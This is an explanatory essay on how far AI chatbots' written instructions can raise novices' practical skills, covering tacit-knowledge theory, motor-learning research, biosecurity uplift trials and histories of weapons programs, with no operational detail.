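# How far text instructions from AI can raise physical and operational skills

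## Skill, knowledge and uplift

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give step-by-step advice on almost any practical task, but even correct advice may not help people do the task better. A medical student may be able to recite every step of a surgical knot and still tie one that slips when she pulls on it. Research on AI and physical skill concerns the difference between knowing the steps and being able to carry them out, and how far text can reduce it.

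### Knowing that and knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its usual names. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot work out how to apply it. He knows *that* many things are true of chess without knowing *how* to play it well.

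Ryle also argued that more facts would never close the gap. If the player were missing a fact about when to use each maxim, he could apply that fact well or badly too, so he would need another fact to apply it well, and so on without end. At some point a person has to act competently without relying on another fact.

Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes their view, intellectualism, on which knowing how to swim is a kind of factual knowledge, namely knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. An obvious objection is that an instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner "that is a way in which you could swim too", and the beginner will still sink. Many intellectualists answer that the beginner knows the fact in the wrong way. One of them, Pavese, uses an analogy with computer programs to explain that a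 person grasps a task in the right, practical way when she can break it down into steps she can already carry out.

For teaching purposes the two camps are close, since both accept that the beginner sinks. Pavese's version is still useful because it suggests that written instructions should work when they break a task down into actions the reader can already perform. "Wrap the thread twice around the needle holder" may be enough for someone who has used a needle holder and nearly useless to someone who has not. Ryle was more pessimistic, writing in 1949 that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Much of the later argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard or impossible to put into words, starts from the same idea.

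### Stages of learning, and skill beyond the fingers

Psychologists usually describe the move from reciting a skill's steps to performing them in three stages, which Paul Fitts and Michael Posner set out in 1967. The American College of Surgeons' *Employ a Structured Approach to Teaching Psychomotor Skills to Enhance Learner Performance* applies these stages to surgical training. In the cognitive stage, a student practicing a surgical knot learns what to do and in what order, and her attempts are erratic because recalling each step takes effort. In the associative stage, she still thinks about each step, but she finds and corrects her errors and the steps begin to flow together. By the autonomous stage, she ties the knot without thinking about it and may no longer be able to recall the steps consciously.

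Instructions help most early in learning a physical skill. *Pilot development with preliminary validation of a skills suturing score*, a study of students learning to stitch, places the main value of instructions and cues in the cognitive stage and treats deliberate practice and feedback as the cornerstone of the associative stage. *Evaluation of laparoscopic knot training in a silicone model* describes the cognitive stage as knowing what to do without necessarily being able to do it, as was true of the student with the sliding loop. Her recitation still has some value, because according to the College, learners who can narrate the steps before they try them are more likely to perform them correctly.

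The scheme is best treated as a convenient vocabulary. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a model of how people learn movement sequences, keeps the three stages but describes the original scheme as a loose interpretation of everyday observations and data on aimed movements.

Dexterity is only part of what a hard practical task demands. Operational skill is the ability to carry out a long procedure with real equipment, in order and on time, and to notice when it goes wrong. A student who ties perfect knots on a practice board may still choose the wrong thread or fail to see that her stitch is too tight. *Instrument for assessing surgical skills related to performing a vascular anastomosis* describes surgery as 75% decision-making and 25% dexterity. These round figures look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, but other work also suggests that surgery takes more than dexterity. *Enhancing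 surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision*, a review, reports that surgical teams with better awareness of their situation make fewer technical errors.

This makes AI advice look more promising than the knot alone would suggest. Choosing materials, ordering the steps and working out why an attempt failed all depend heavily on factual knowledge, which text conveys well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested these skills together with physical work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to reach a set of goals without protocols or human guidance, so participants had to plan and make choices as well as handle equipment. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, want future studies to score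 finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. That seems right, since an AI system could help a great deal with finding information, planning and troubleshooting but hardly at all with physical execution.

### Performance during practice, and learning

A student who ties a good knot at the end of a lesson has performed well, but whether she has learned to tie it depends on whether she can still do it a month later. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations measurable during practice or straight after it. People sometimes learn a good deal while their scores stay the same, and sometimes improve quickly during training but retain little.

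Researchers therefore test people again later. In a retention test they wait, remove any training aids, and have the learner do the same task. In a transfer test they change the task or the setting. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, show why the wait matters. They taught 38 junior surgical residents to join tiny blood vessels under a microscope. Half took four training sessions in one day, and half took the same four sessions a week apart. At the end of training the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. A month later the weekly group was faster, used fewer hand movements and earned higher ratings from experts who did not know which group they were watching. In the transfer test, an operation on a live, anaesthetised rat, the experts again rated the weekly group higher, although both groups took about the same time.

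A retention test can mislead, though, because it measures performance on a particular day. Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, in *Fundamental distinctions and definitions in motor learning*, point out that someone may do badly because of tiredness or nerves and have forgotten nothing. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 60% of their gain in quality. On a second attempt minutes later, however, their speed returned to its level at the end of the course, so part of the apparent loss was probably temporary. Students who had learned from videos alone matched the tutored students at the end of the course but had slowed down more a year later (by a median of 9.1 minutes against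 3.9). This is only a hint about the effects of learning without a teacher, because the groups were small and all five students who dropped out came from the video group.

These tests are awkward to apply to AI advice because a chatbot is a training aid that the learner can usually keep. Testing someone with the chatbot is the right way to find out whether she can do a task tomorrow with its help, but it reveals little about what she could do without it.

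### Uplift and its comparison group

Uplift is the gain in what people achieve with an AI system over what similar people achieve without it, usually using only the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the term because it presupposes a direction of effect, and because safety researchers use it for dangerous gains while researchers on human performance use it for any gain. It recommends plainly describing the design instead, as a trial estimating the effect of a given system on a given outcome, for a specified group of people, compared with a specified alternative. The term is still in use, but uplift can be zero or negative.

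The meaning of an uplift figure depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have nothing mostly measures the value of having any instructions at all. A more useful comparison group has internet access, since that is what a person without AI would use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, explains that this group may still get help from AI, because search engines now build it into their results and participants can consult a chatbot at home. Either kind of help shrinks the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

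Studies also differ in what they count as an achievement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured knowledge uplift. Novices (people with little or no training in the task) answered biology questions and solved coding problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, defines "real uplift" as an AI system raising an untrained person's practical skill to the point where they can competently perform a complex technical task. By this definition, a novice who improves but still performs poorly has not reached real uplift, and a study that records only success or failure will miss the improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that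 uplift in general is not well defined. They advise researchers to describe the person, the aim and the available resources first, and then choose a measure that fits.

AI companies and governments want these numbers mainly because of biology. Language models now beat experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, and the worry is that they could help untrained people acquire skills that are useful in medicine but could also be used in an attack. In 2023 a White House executive order, since revoked, called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Romero-Severson and colleagues believe skill is the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. If they are right, a model's exam results are weak evidence of the danger, and evaluators have to watch people attempt the work. The same trials also show whether AI helps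 train legitimate technicians.

### Reading the numbers

In an invented example, 100 beginners spend an afternoon learning a surgical knot. Of the 50 who have an AI system and the internet, 15 tie a knot that holds. Of the 50 who have only the internet, 10 do. The base rate is the success rate of the group without AI, here 20%. The risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's, here 30% over 20%, or 1.5. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. Risk ratios need care when successes are rare. If two people succeed in one group of 50 and one succeeds in the other, the ratio is 2, but the difference is a single person.

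When outcomes are scores, researchers often report a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose judges mark every knot out of 100, the AI group averages 62, the internet group averages 58, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. The standardized mean difference is then 4/10 = 0.4. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 66% of the people without it. Because the units cancel, researchers can compare a study that timed people with one that graded them.

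Chance may have put a few quick learners in the AI group. A 95% confidence interval accounts for such chance differences, using a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the risk ratio of 1.5, the interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 3.0, so the results are compatible with an AI system that cuts the success rate by a quarter and with one that triples it. With ten times as many beginners and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.2 to 1.9.

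A credible interval can be read more directly, but it requires starting assumptions. The researcher first states how plausible each possible success rate seemed beforehand, then updates on the data. If the starting assumptions and the model are sound, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside the resulting 95% interval. A researcher who began by treating all success rates as equally likely would get nearly the same interval for the knots, and could add that the AI group's true success rate has about an 87% probability of being higher.

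The main outcome in the study by Hong and colleagues was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it managed to do. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is too wide to rule out much. They then pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures make a modest gain more likely than none, but no gain is still possible.

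An odds ratio can also be mistaken for a ratio of success rates. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. The *LLM Novice Uplift* study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval printed beside that figure is for an odds ratio. Dividing the two accuracy rates gives about 3.4.

### Two answers that can both be true

People who expect AI guidance to raise skill and people who doubt it predict different outcomes for the student learning her knot. The first group expects her to get through the cognitive stage faster, because the chatbot answers her questions as they come up, and to reach useful practice days earlier than she would have by searching. The second group expects her to gain mostly fluency. She can explain the knot, and her practice goes smoothly while the instructions are on the screen, but she mistakes this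 for skill. Soderstrom and Bjork review evidence that learners often misread smooth practice as lasting learning, so the second prediction doesn't require a special theory about AI.

A person's skill can improve while her calibration, the match between how well she expects to do and how well she does, gets worse. She might tie her first sound knot in two days instead of the four she would otherwise have needed, but believe she will succeed nine times in ten when the true figure is three. A study that measures only skill or only calibration will miss one of these changes.

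In the Hong trial, people with AI got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and succeeded about six days sooner in one task, but they completed the core sequence no more often. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The two groups rated their own performance about equally. These results are some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI gives people false confidence, at least for people who spend eight weeks finding out whether the advice works. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plan and never tries it would not have their confidence corrected in this way.

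## Tacit knowledge and the argument that text cannot pass it on

Many scholars of weapons programs would have predicted that few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues would complete the core tasks, with or without a chatbot. They think hard practical work depends on tacit knowledge, which written advice cannot supply, whether it comes from a manual or an AI system.

### Polanyi's bicycle

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began with things "that we know but cannot tell". He could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, and he could have gone on riding even if his theory of it were quite wrong. A cyclist who begins to tip stays up by steering toward the side she is falling to, and for a given lean her curve has to be four times as sharp at half the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows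 this rule, and it would not help a beginner, who would fall before she could work out how far to steer.

Polanyi explained such cases by separating what people attend to from what they rely on. A batter attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he loses the stroke. Recognition works similarly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and knew him only when he saw a film of the man walking about. Fuchs could hardly have listed the cues he relied on. Polanyi added that medical students can learn every symptom in a textbook and still be unable to use that knowledge until they have practiced applying it at the bedside.

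Polanyi granted that breaking a skill down into its movements can help in training. Instructions still leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own effort, discovering "something we have not been able to tell him". So a learner who has the text and keeps trying may acquire the skill. Polanyi also held that all knowledge rests on tacit understanding, including our grasp of what a sentence means. If he was right, we learn little about how hard a task is from the fact that it needs tacit knowledge, because following a cake recipe needs it too.

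### The laser builders

In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how tacit knowledge passes, or fails to pass, between laboratories. He followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Success was easy to judge because a laser either works or doesn't. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff at length. He later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built its simpler version could make another in a few days.

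Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Laboratories learned the technique through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved between them. Even after a visit, builders often failed and went back with more questions. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser of its own, and Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

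Scientists deliberately left details out of some of the articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. In a later *Q&A* with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of the wire that ran from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Builders who had seen a working laser placed the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only a circuit diagram stood it on the bench because it was heavy, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

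Builders could also pick up false requirements. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly from templates, an American one used aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from text, and he noted that a laboratory might reinvent it without any help. He also noted that he had chosen a case that suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was too new for the builders to have learned its tricks as students. He mentioned a recent, exceptionally thorough article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build from the article, and its staff began by telephoning the people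 who wrote it.

Such failures can last a long time. Western laboratories took about 20 years, until 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed missing know-how for at least some of the delay. *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial, called the importance of tacit knowledge "moot" and noted that the two sides had also distrusted each other.

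### Relational, somatic and collective

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of how people deal with one another, as when they keep secrets or do not realize what the other person lacks. The wire on the laser is an example, and a single sentence would have passed it on once somebody had noticed it. Somatic tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of how human bodies and brains work. For example, there is a rule for balancing a bicycle, but no rider can apply it fast enough.

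Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people absorb it by living there. Taber, reviewing the book, reports that Collins described individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge that society holds. In an example from Collins's laser paper, an algebra student knows that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, and on a Tuesday as on a Monday, though no teacher ever told her so. A complete list of such conventions would be endless.

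Collins thought humans could draw on this kind of knowledge and machines could not. Language models have since made that harder to believe, at least for conventions like the use of *x*, which they follow well enough to do advanced mathematics. The models learned these conventions from examples, mostly in text, rather than from explicit rules. Text can therefore pass on more than it states, at least when the learner has an enormous amount of it.

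### The argument against chatbots

People often conclude from this work that chatbots cannot raise novices to dangerous ability, because dangerous tasks need tacit skill, text cannot convey it, and chatbots supply text. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, comes close to this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that even error-free AI instructions are only explicit data and give the reader neither laboratory skill nor the expertise to adjust for local conditions. In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher raises the related worry that AI might leave the tacit barrier in place and only make the explicit parts look easy.

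The argument is incomplete because novices can gain a skill through practice even if nobody has conveyed it to them, as everyone does when learning to ride a bicycle. Its conclusion follows only if practice is also infeasible, because it would take too long or require a teacher or a team.

### What weapons programs needed

Nuclear weapons provide historical evidence that dangerous work needs tacit skill. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to recreate much of the craft.

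Their strongest evidence, set out in the 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is how long copying the bomb took. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

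These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after the war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the nuclear material itself took a massive effort. Both countries eventually succeeded, so the record shows a delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude weapon fairly quickly.

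Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the tacit-knowledge argument about biology in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014). She argues that a program does well when its staff create and share knowledge, and that secrecy hinders both by keeping them from learning from one another. Her later article describes a Soviet plant that received extensive protocols from the institute that had designed a weapon. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

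Much of this has little to do with manual skill. In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) point to rigid planning and faked results in the Soviet program and to poor coordination and low priority in the American one. Some of the missing knowledge was what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal, meaning that it is spread across a team, with no member having all of it, and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. The only terrorist group she studied, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, failed despite having enough money and stability to operate, in her words, "more like a state".

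She also interviewed former weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking them whether a terrorist group could do what they had done. They first said that of course it could. When she had them go through the work stage by stage, they kept adding people and expertise the group would need, and came to doubt their first answer. This suggests that experts lose sight of how much they know.

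### The reply from SecureBio

Other scientists think the barrier is much lower. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others complained in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to the intuition of a senior scientist. They prefer to grade skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to spot common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years.

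Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they deny that it protects anyone, because they believe the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills.

Their evidence that those skills are easy to acquire is mostly that many people have them. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. But a degree takes years, and most of these people had courses, teachers and equipped laboratories. The numbers show that the skills are common, but not that a beginner working alone can acquire them in weeks. The learning times are estimates by experienced scientists, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees were experienced scientists too. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't settle how easily beginners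 acquire the skills, since a low success rate after eight weeks would be unsurprising if a long procedure takes "weeks to months" to master.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The SecureBio essay covers only laboratory procedures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a program as successful only if it produces a weapon that can cause mass casualties, and she objects to assessments that stop at the laboratory. She could be right about large programs while Jia and colleagues are right about basic skills. In that case, her history is less reassuring the more harm someone could do with far less than the Soviet program attempted, and a history of state programs is poor evidence about that. She also doesn't claim that the barrier is permanent. When a reviewer asked why not let hostile groups waste their money on something so difficult, she answered that what is unachievable in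 one context may be achievable in another.

### How much of a skill is made of facts

The claim that text cannot convey tacit skill seems most plausible if skill is separate from factual knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, reject that separation in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They argue that motor skill includes motor acuity, the precision with which a person carries out a chosen movement, which may not involve facts at all. It also includes knowing what to do, as when a tennis player sees where her opponent is standing and switches to a drop shot. Both abilities improve with practice.

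The standard counterexample is H.M., a patient who could not form lasting new memories after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Neuroscientists took this to show that people can learn skills without learning facts. Stanley and Krakauer reply that only H.M.'s acuity improved. Because he could not remember the task, other people had to tell him what to do each time, and he could never have built up the knowledge of what to do that tennis requires.

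The laser builders Collins studied were experienced laboratory physicists, and much of what they lacked was factual, such as how close the capacitor had to be and how rough the electrodes could be. Collins's best-known case is therefore weak evidence about manual dexterity and better evidence about facts that nobody wrote down, which a more complete text could have contained. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

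Stanley and Krakauer think a person can know a fact without being able to state it, so they are not defending manuals. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who is skilled at fighting left-handers but can explain his method only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how you fight a southpaw". A pupil watching him can learn from that, but not from a transcript of his words.

Toner (2014) replied to their paper in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport* and agreed, citing evidence from top athletes. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013) objected in their reply, *Knowledge and skill*, that the paper still treats knowledge and skill as two different kinds of thing. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think neither side of the wider debate has explained what practice contributes to knowing how to do something.

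The claim that text cannot pass on tacit knowledge is too broad. Text can convey relational knowledge once someone has noticed the missing detail and is willing to share it. For somatic knowledge, text can describe which movement to attempt, but the learner needs repetition to perform it precisely. A team's communal knowledge is the hardest to convey in text because no member could write all of it down.

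### Advice between attempts

Current chatbots accept images as well as text, so a learner can photograph a failed attempt and ask what went wrong, though a photograph will not show every fault. The larger change from a manual is that she can ask a question, try again and ask another. In 1971, a builder working from a journal article had to telephone someone to ask why his laser didn't work, and the laboratories that succeeded telephoned often. Some of what they gained from those calls must have come from the back-and-forth, which a chatbot also provides.

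A chatbot looks much like the people in Collins's story who had all the details of the laser without ever having built it. However, two failures are not many, and a model's training data includes accounts from many people who have done practical work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored about twice as high as virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

But a model can troubleshoot only what the learner reports. A beginner who doesn't know that the length of a wire matters will not mention it, and unless the model asks or a photograph shows the wire, its advice will miss the problem. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further, arguing that someone without basic skills cannot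 tell when an AI system's instructions contain a critical error.

Practice exposes some of these errors, since it is easy to see that a laser does not work, but it doesn't always reveal the cause. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not explain why the copy failed, and gave up.

### The claim that matters most

The argument that chatbots give novices little help with dangerous tasks depends mostly on the claim that these tasks need tacit skill, and in particular on which kind they need. If a task needs only precise handling that a beginner can learn in a few weeks, it hardly matters that text cannot convey it, because she can practice. If a task needs judgment that takes years to develop, practice is too slow, and AI advice would have to replace that judgment. A lone novice could not do work that depends on a team's shared habits, even with very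 good advice.

History is a poor guide here because the best-documented programs were large, secret and over long before chatbots existed. Researchers could learn more by watching novices practice on proxy tasks, which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and recording where each person gets stuck. If most novices struggle with the equipment at first and improve steadily with repetition, that would support Jia and colleagues. If they soon handle the equipment well but cannot work out why their results are poor, they lack judgment, and comparing novices with and without AI would show whether advice can make up for that lack.

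Researchers could also turn Collins's story into an experiment by giving several groups the same written account of a harmless device, then letting one group question a chatbot and another telephone someone who has built one. If the chatbot group got its devices working as often as the telephone group, it would be much harder to argue that know-how passes only between people who have done the work.

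## What spoken and written instruction does to movement

Written advice can at least tell a beginner which movement to attempt, and how much that helps depends on what the advice is about. Someone teaching the medical student her surgical knot could name the goal ("the finished knot should lie flat"), suggest a strategy ("cross your hands on every other throw"), direct her attention ("watch the thread tighten") or describe what her body should do ("keep your wrists loose"). Each of these fits in a line of text, so a chatbot can supply them as easily as a teacher can. Researchers have mostly studied advice about strategy and attention, nearly always with brief movements such as pointing at a target or putting a golf ball.

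### Why a good strategy can stop working

Mazzoni and Krakauer, in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), asked 18 people to move a cursor to eight on-screen targets, spaced 45° apart in a ring, by turning their wrists. The researchers then rotated the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise from where the hand was pointing. After two misses, they told one group what had happened and how to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise. Errors fell to nearly zero at once, but as people kept following the advice, the cursor missed the real target by more and more.

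The participants were still following the strategy, but they were also adapting, without noticing, to the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went. They aimed at the neighboring target, and the cursor landed 45° away on the target they wanted. Unconscious adaptation shrinks such gaps, and here that meant moving the cursor off the real target and toward its neighbor. When the researchers told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the real target, they missed by only 19° on average, which shows how far they had adapted. In interviews afterward, all of them said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none could explain why they had.

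Over the first 24 movements, the group with the strategy adapted about as fast as a group without one, so knowing the strategy had not replaced the slower learning. The experiment is artificial because the strategy requires people to aim away from where they want the cursor to go. Most practical advice doesn't create this conflict between a learner's intention and her adaptation, so her results should seldom drift as badly.

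The later paper *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* confirms that unconscious adaptation can override a strategy, but also reports that people can adjust the strategy and get back on target. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, had people learn a conscious aiming strategy and then reach for targets under a 30° rotation. Those told that the same strategy would work again did better at first but still had to adapt gradually.

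Unconscious adaptation doesn't fully replace conscious aiming either. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that it leveled off even over five consecutive days of training, so conscious aiming can keep contributing. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* illustrates how the two work together with a skipper who deliberately sets her sails for a heading, then holds it by responding to the pull of the rope without thinking. Words can help her choose how to set the sails, but they help much less with handling the rope.

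Researchers disagree about whether a conscious strategy interferes with the slower, unconscious learning. Mazzoni and Krakauer saw no interference early on, but *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* describes the two as competing, because the same errors drive both. If that is right, advice that removes most of a learner's errors also reduces how much she learns unconsciously.

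### The wheels or the feet

Instructions can also change what a learner pays attention to. In 1998 the movement scientist Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues published two experiments on this. In one, people learned to use a ski simulator, a platform that slides from side to side on wheels, and the researchers told some to concentrate on the wheels and others on their feet. In the other, people learned to balance on a platform while concentrating on either markers attached to it or their feet. Although the feet were directly above the wheels and just behind the markers, people who concentrated on the wheels or markers learned better.

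Attention to the effect of a movement, such as the motion of the wheels, is called an external focus, and attention to the body is called an internal focus. Wulf's explanation, the constrained action hypothesis, is that people who think about their limbs start to control them consciously, which disrupts processes that normally run automatically, while thinking about the effect does not interfere with them.

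If the hypothesis is right, a chatbot should tell a beginner to watch the thread and say little about her wrists. This would change only a word or two of the instruction.

Chua, Wulf and three colleagues (2021) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*. They measured the advantage of an external focus over an internal one with Hedges' *g*, a standardized mean difference corrected for small samples. The advantage was 0.264 during practice (73 studies), 0.583 on later retention tests, which gave no reminder of where to focus, and 0.584 on transfer tests. The retention result means that the average person who had practiced with an external focus did better than about 72% of those who had practiced with an internal one. The advantage did not differ reliably with age, health or skill.

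Some researchers have looked for even better wording. *The farther, the better?* (Zang, Guo and Wang, 2025) compared near and far external focuses across 20 trials. A cricket batter might attend to his hands (internal focus), the bat (near external) or the flight of the ball (far external). The far focus worked better than the near one overall, but not clearly so for novices. Favre-Bulle, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024) pooled 12 sports studies in *The effectiveness of different attentional foci* and found that an external focus had a large advantage over control instructions at the end of training (effect size 0.99), though they advise caution because the results were inconsistent. They also describe a proposal that learners attend to the body while preparing a movement and to the movement's effect while making it.

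### How much of the advantage is real

In *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (2024), McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalyzed the studies that Chua and colleagues had reviewed three years earlier. They found that most of the advantage disappeared, and estimated a *g* of 0.01 for performance, 0.15 for retention and 0.09 for transfer.

McKay and colleagues blame selective reporting. Small studies give noisy results, and if researchers and journals mostly publish the impressive ones, the published average will be too high. Chua and colleagues had tested for this by averaging only the results that fell short of statistical significance, since a preference for significant results could not have inflated those. That average still favored an external focus, so they concluded that no amount of bias could fully account for the effect. McKay and colleagues reply that the test fails if results that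 just miss significance, or that point in the expected direction, are also more likely to be published. They fitted 36 models with different assumptions about the effect and about which results go unpublished, then averaged them, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data best.

The 40 learning studies in the 2021 review had 1,274 participants, or about 32 per study. A two-group study would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *g* of 0.15. If the corrected estimate is about right, hardly any of these studies could have detected the effect reliably, and most of the large effects they reported were due to chance.

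The correction may also have gone too far, as McKay and colleagues acknowledge. The method starts from even odds that the average effect is exactly zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the method pulls estimates toward zero twice, through its starting assumptions about the size of any effect and through the weight it gives to there being none. McKay and colleagues' credible interval for retention runs from −0.17 to 0.74, which includes no benefit and a benefit larger than the one Chua and colleagues reported. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether an external focus helps by a meaningful amount.

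Both teams concentrated on the average, but a coach or patient also needs to know how often an external focus gives worse results than an internal one. In *Beyond the pooled mean*, Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the spread of 200 published results. An internal focus came out ahead in 14 of 100 performance results, 7 of 49 retention results and 7 of 23 transfer results. For retention, they estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.65 and 2.01. The evidence against an external focus was strongest for transfer, which is a problem for teachers, who want skills to carry over to new situations.

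Zeng and colleagues also applied trim-and-fill, a simpler correction for missing studies, which left the retention effect at about 0.48 but cut the transfer effect from 0.51 to 0.18. They say the 200 results came from a wider search than the 2021 review's, but McKay and colleagues, who assembled the data, used only studies from that review. All three analyses therefore rest on the same experiments and can't confirm one another.

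New experiments would help more, especially if their plans were published in advance, which was not true of any of the pooled studies. *Do the effects last?* (Nevo, Halperin and Ziv, 2024) had such a plan. In the experiment, 30 physical education students putted golf balls two meters on each of four days. Each day they took 15 putts while concentrating on the swing of their arms, 15 while concentrating on the swing of the club, and 15 after a reminder to stand at the correct distance from the ball. The wording made no significant difference over the four days, but the average miss fell from 35 centimeters on the first day to 24 on the last.

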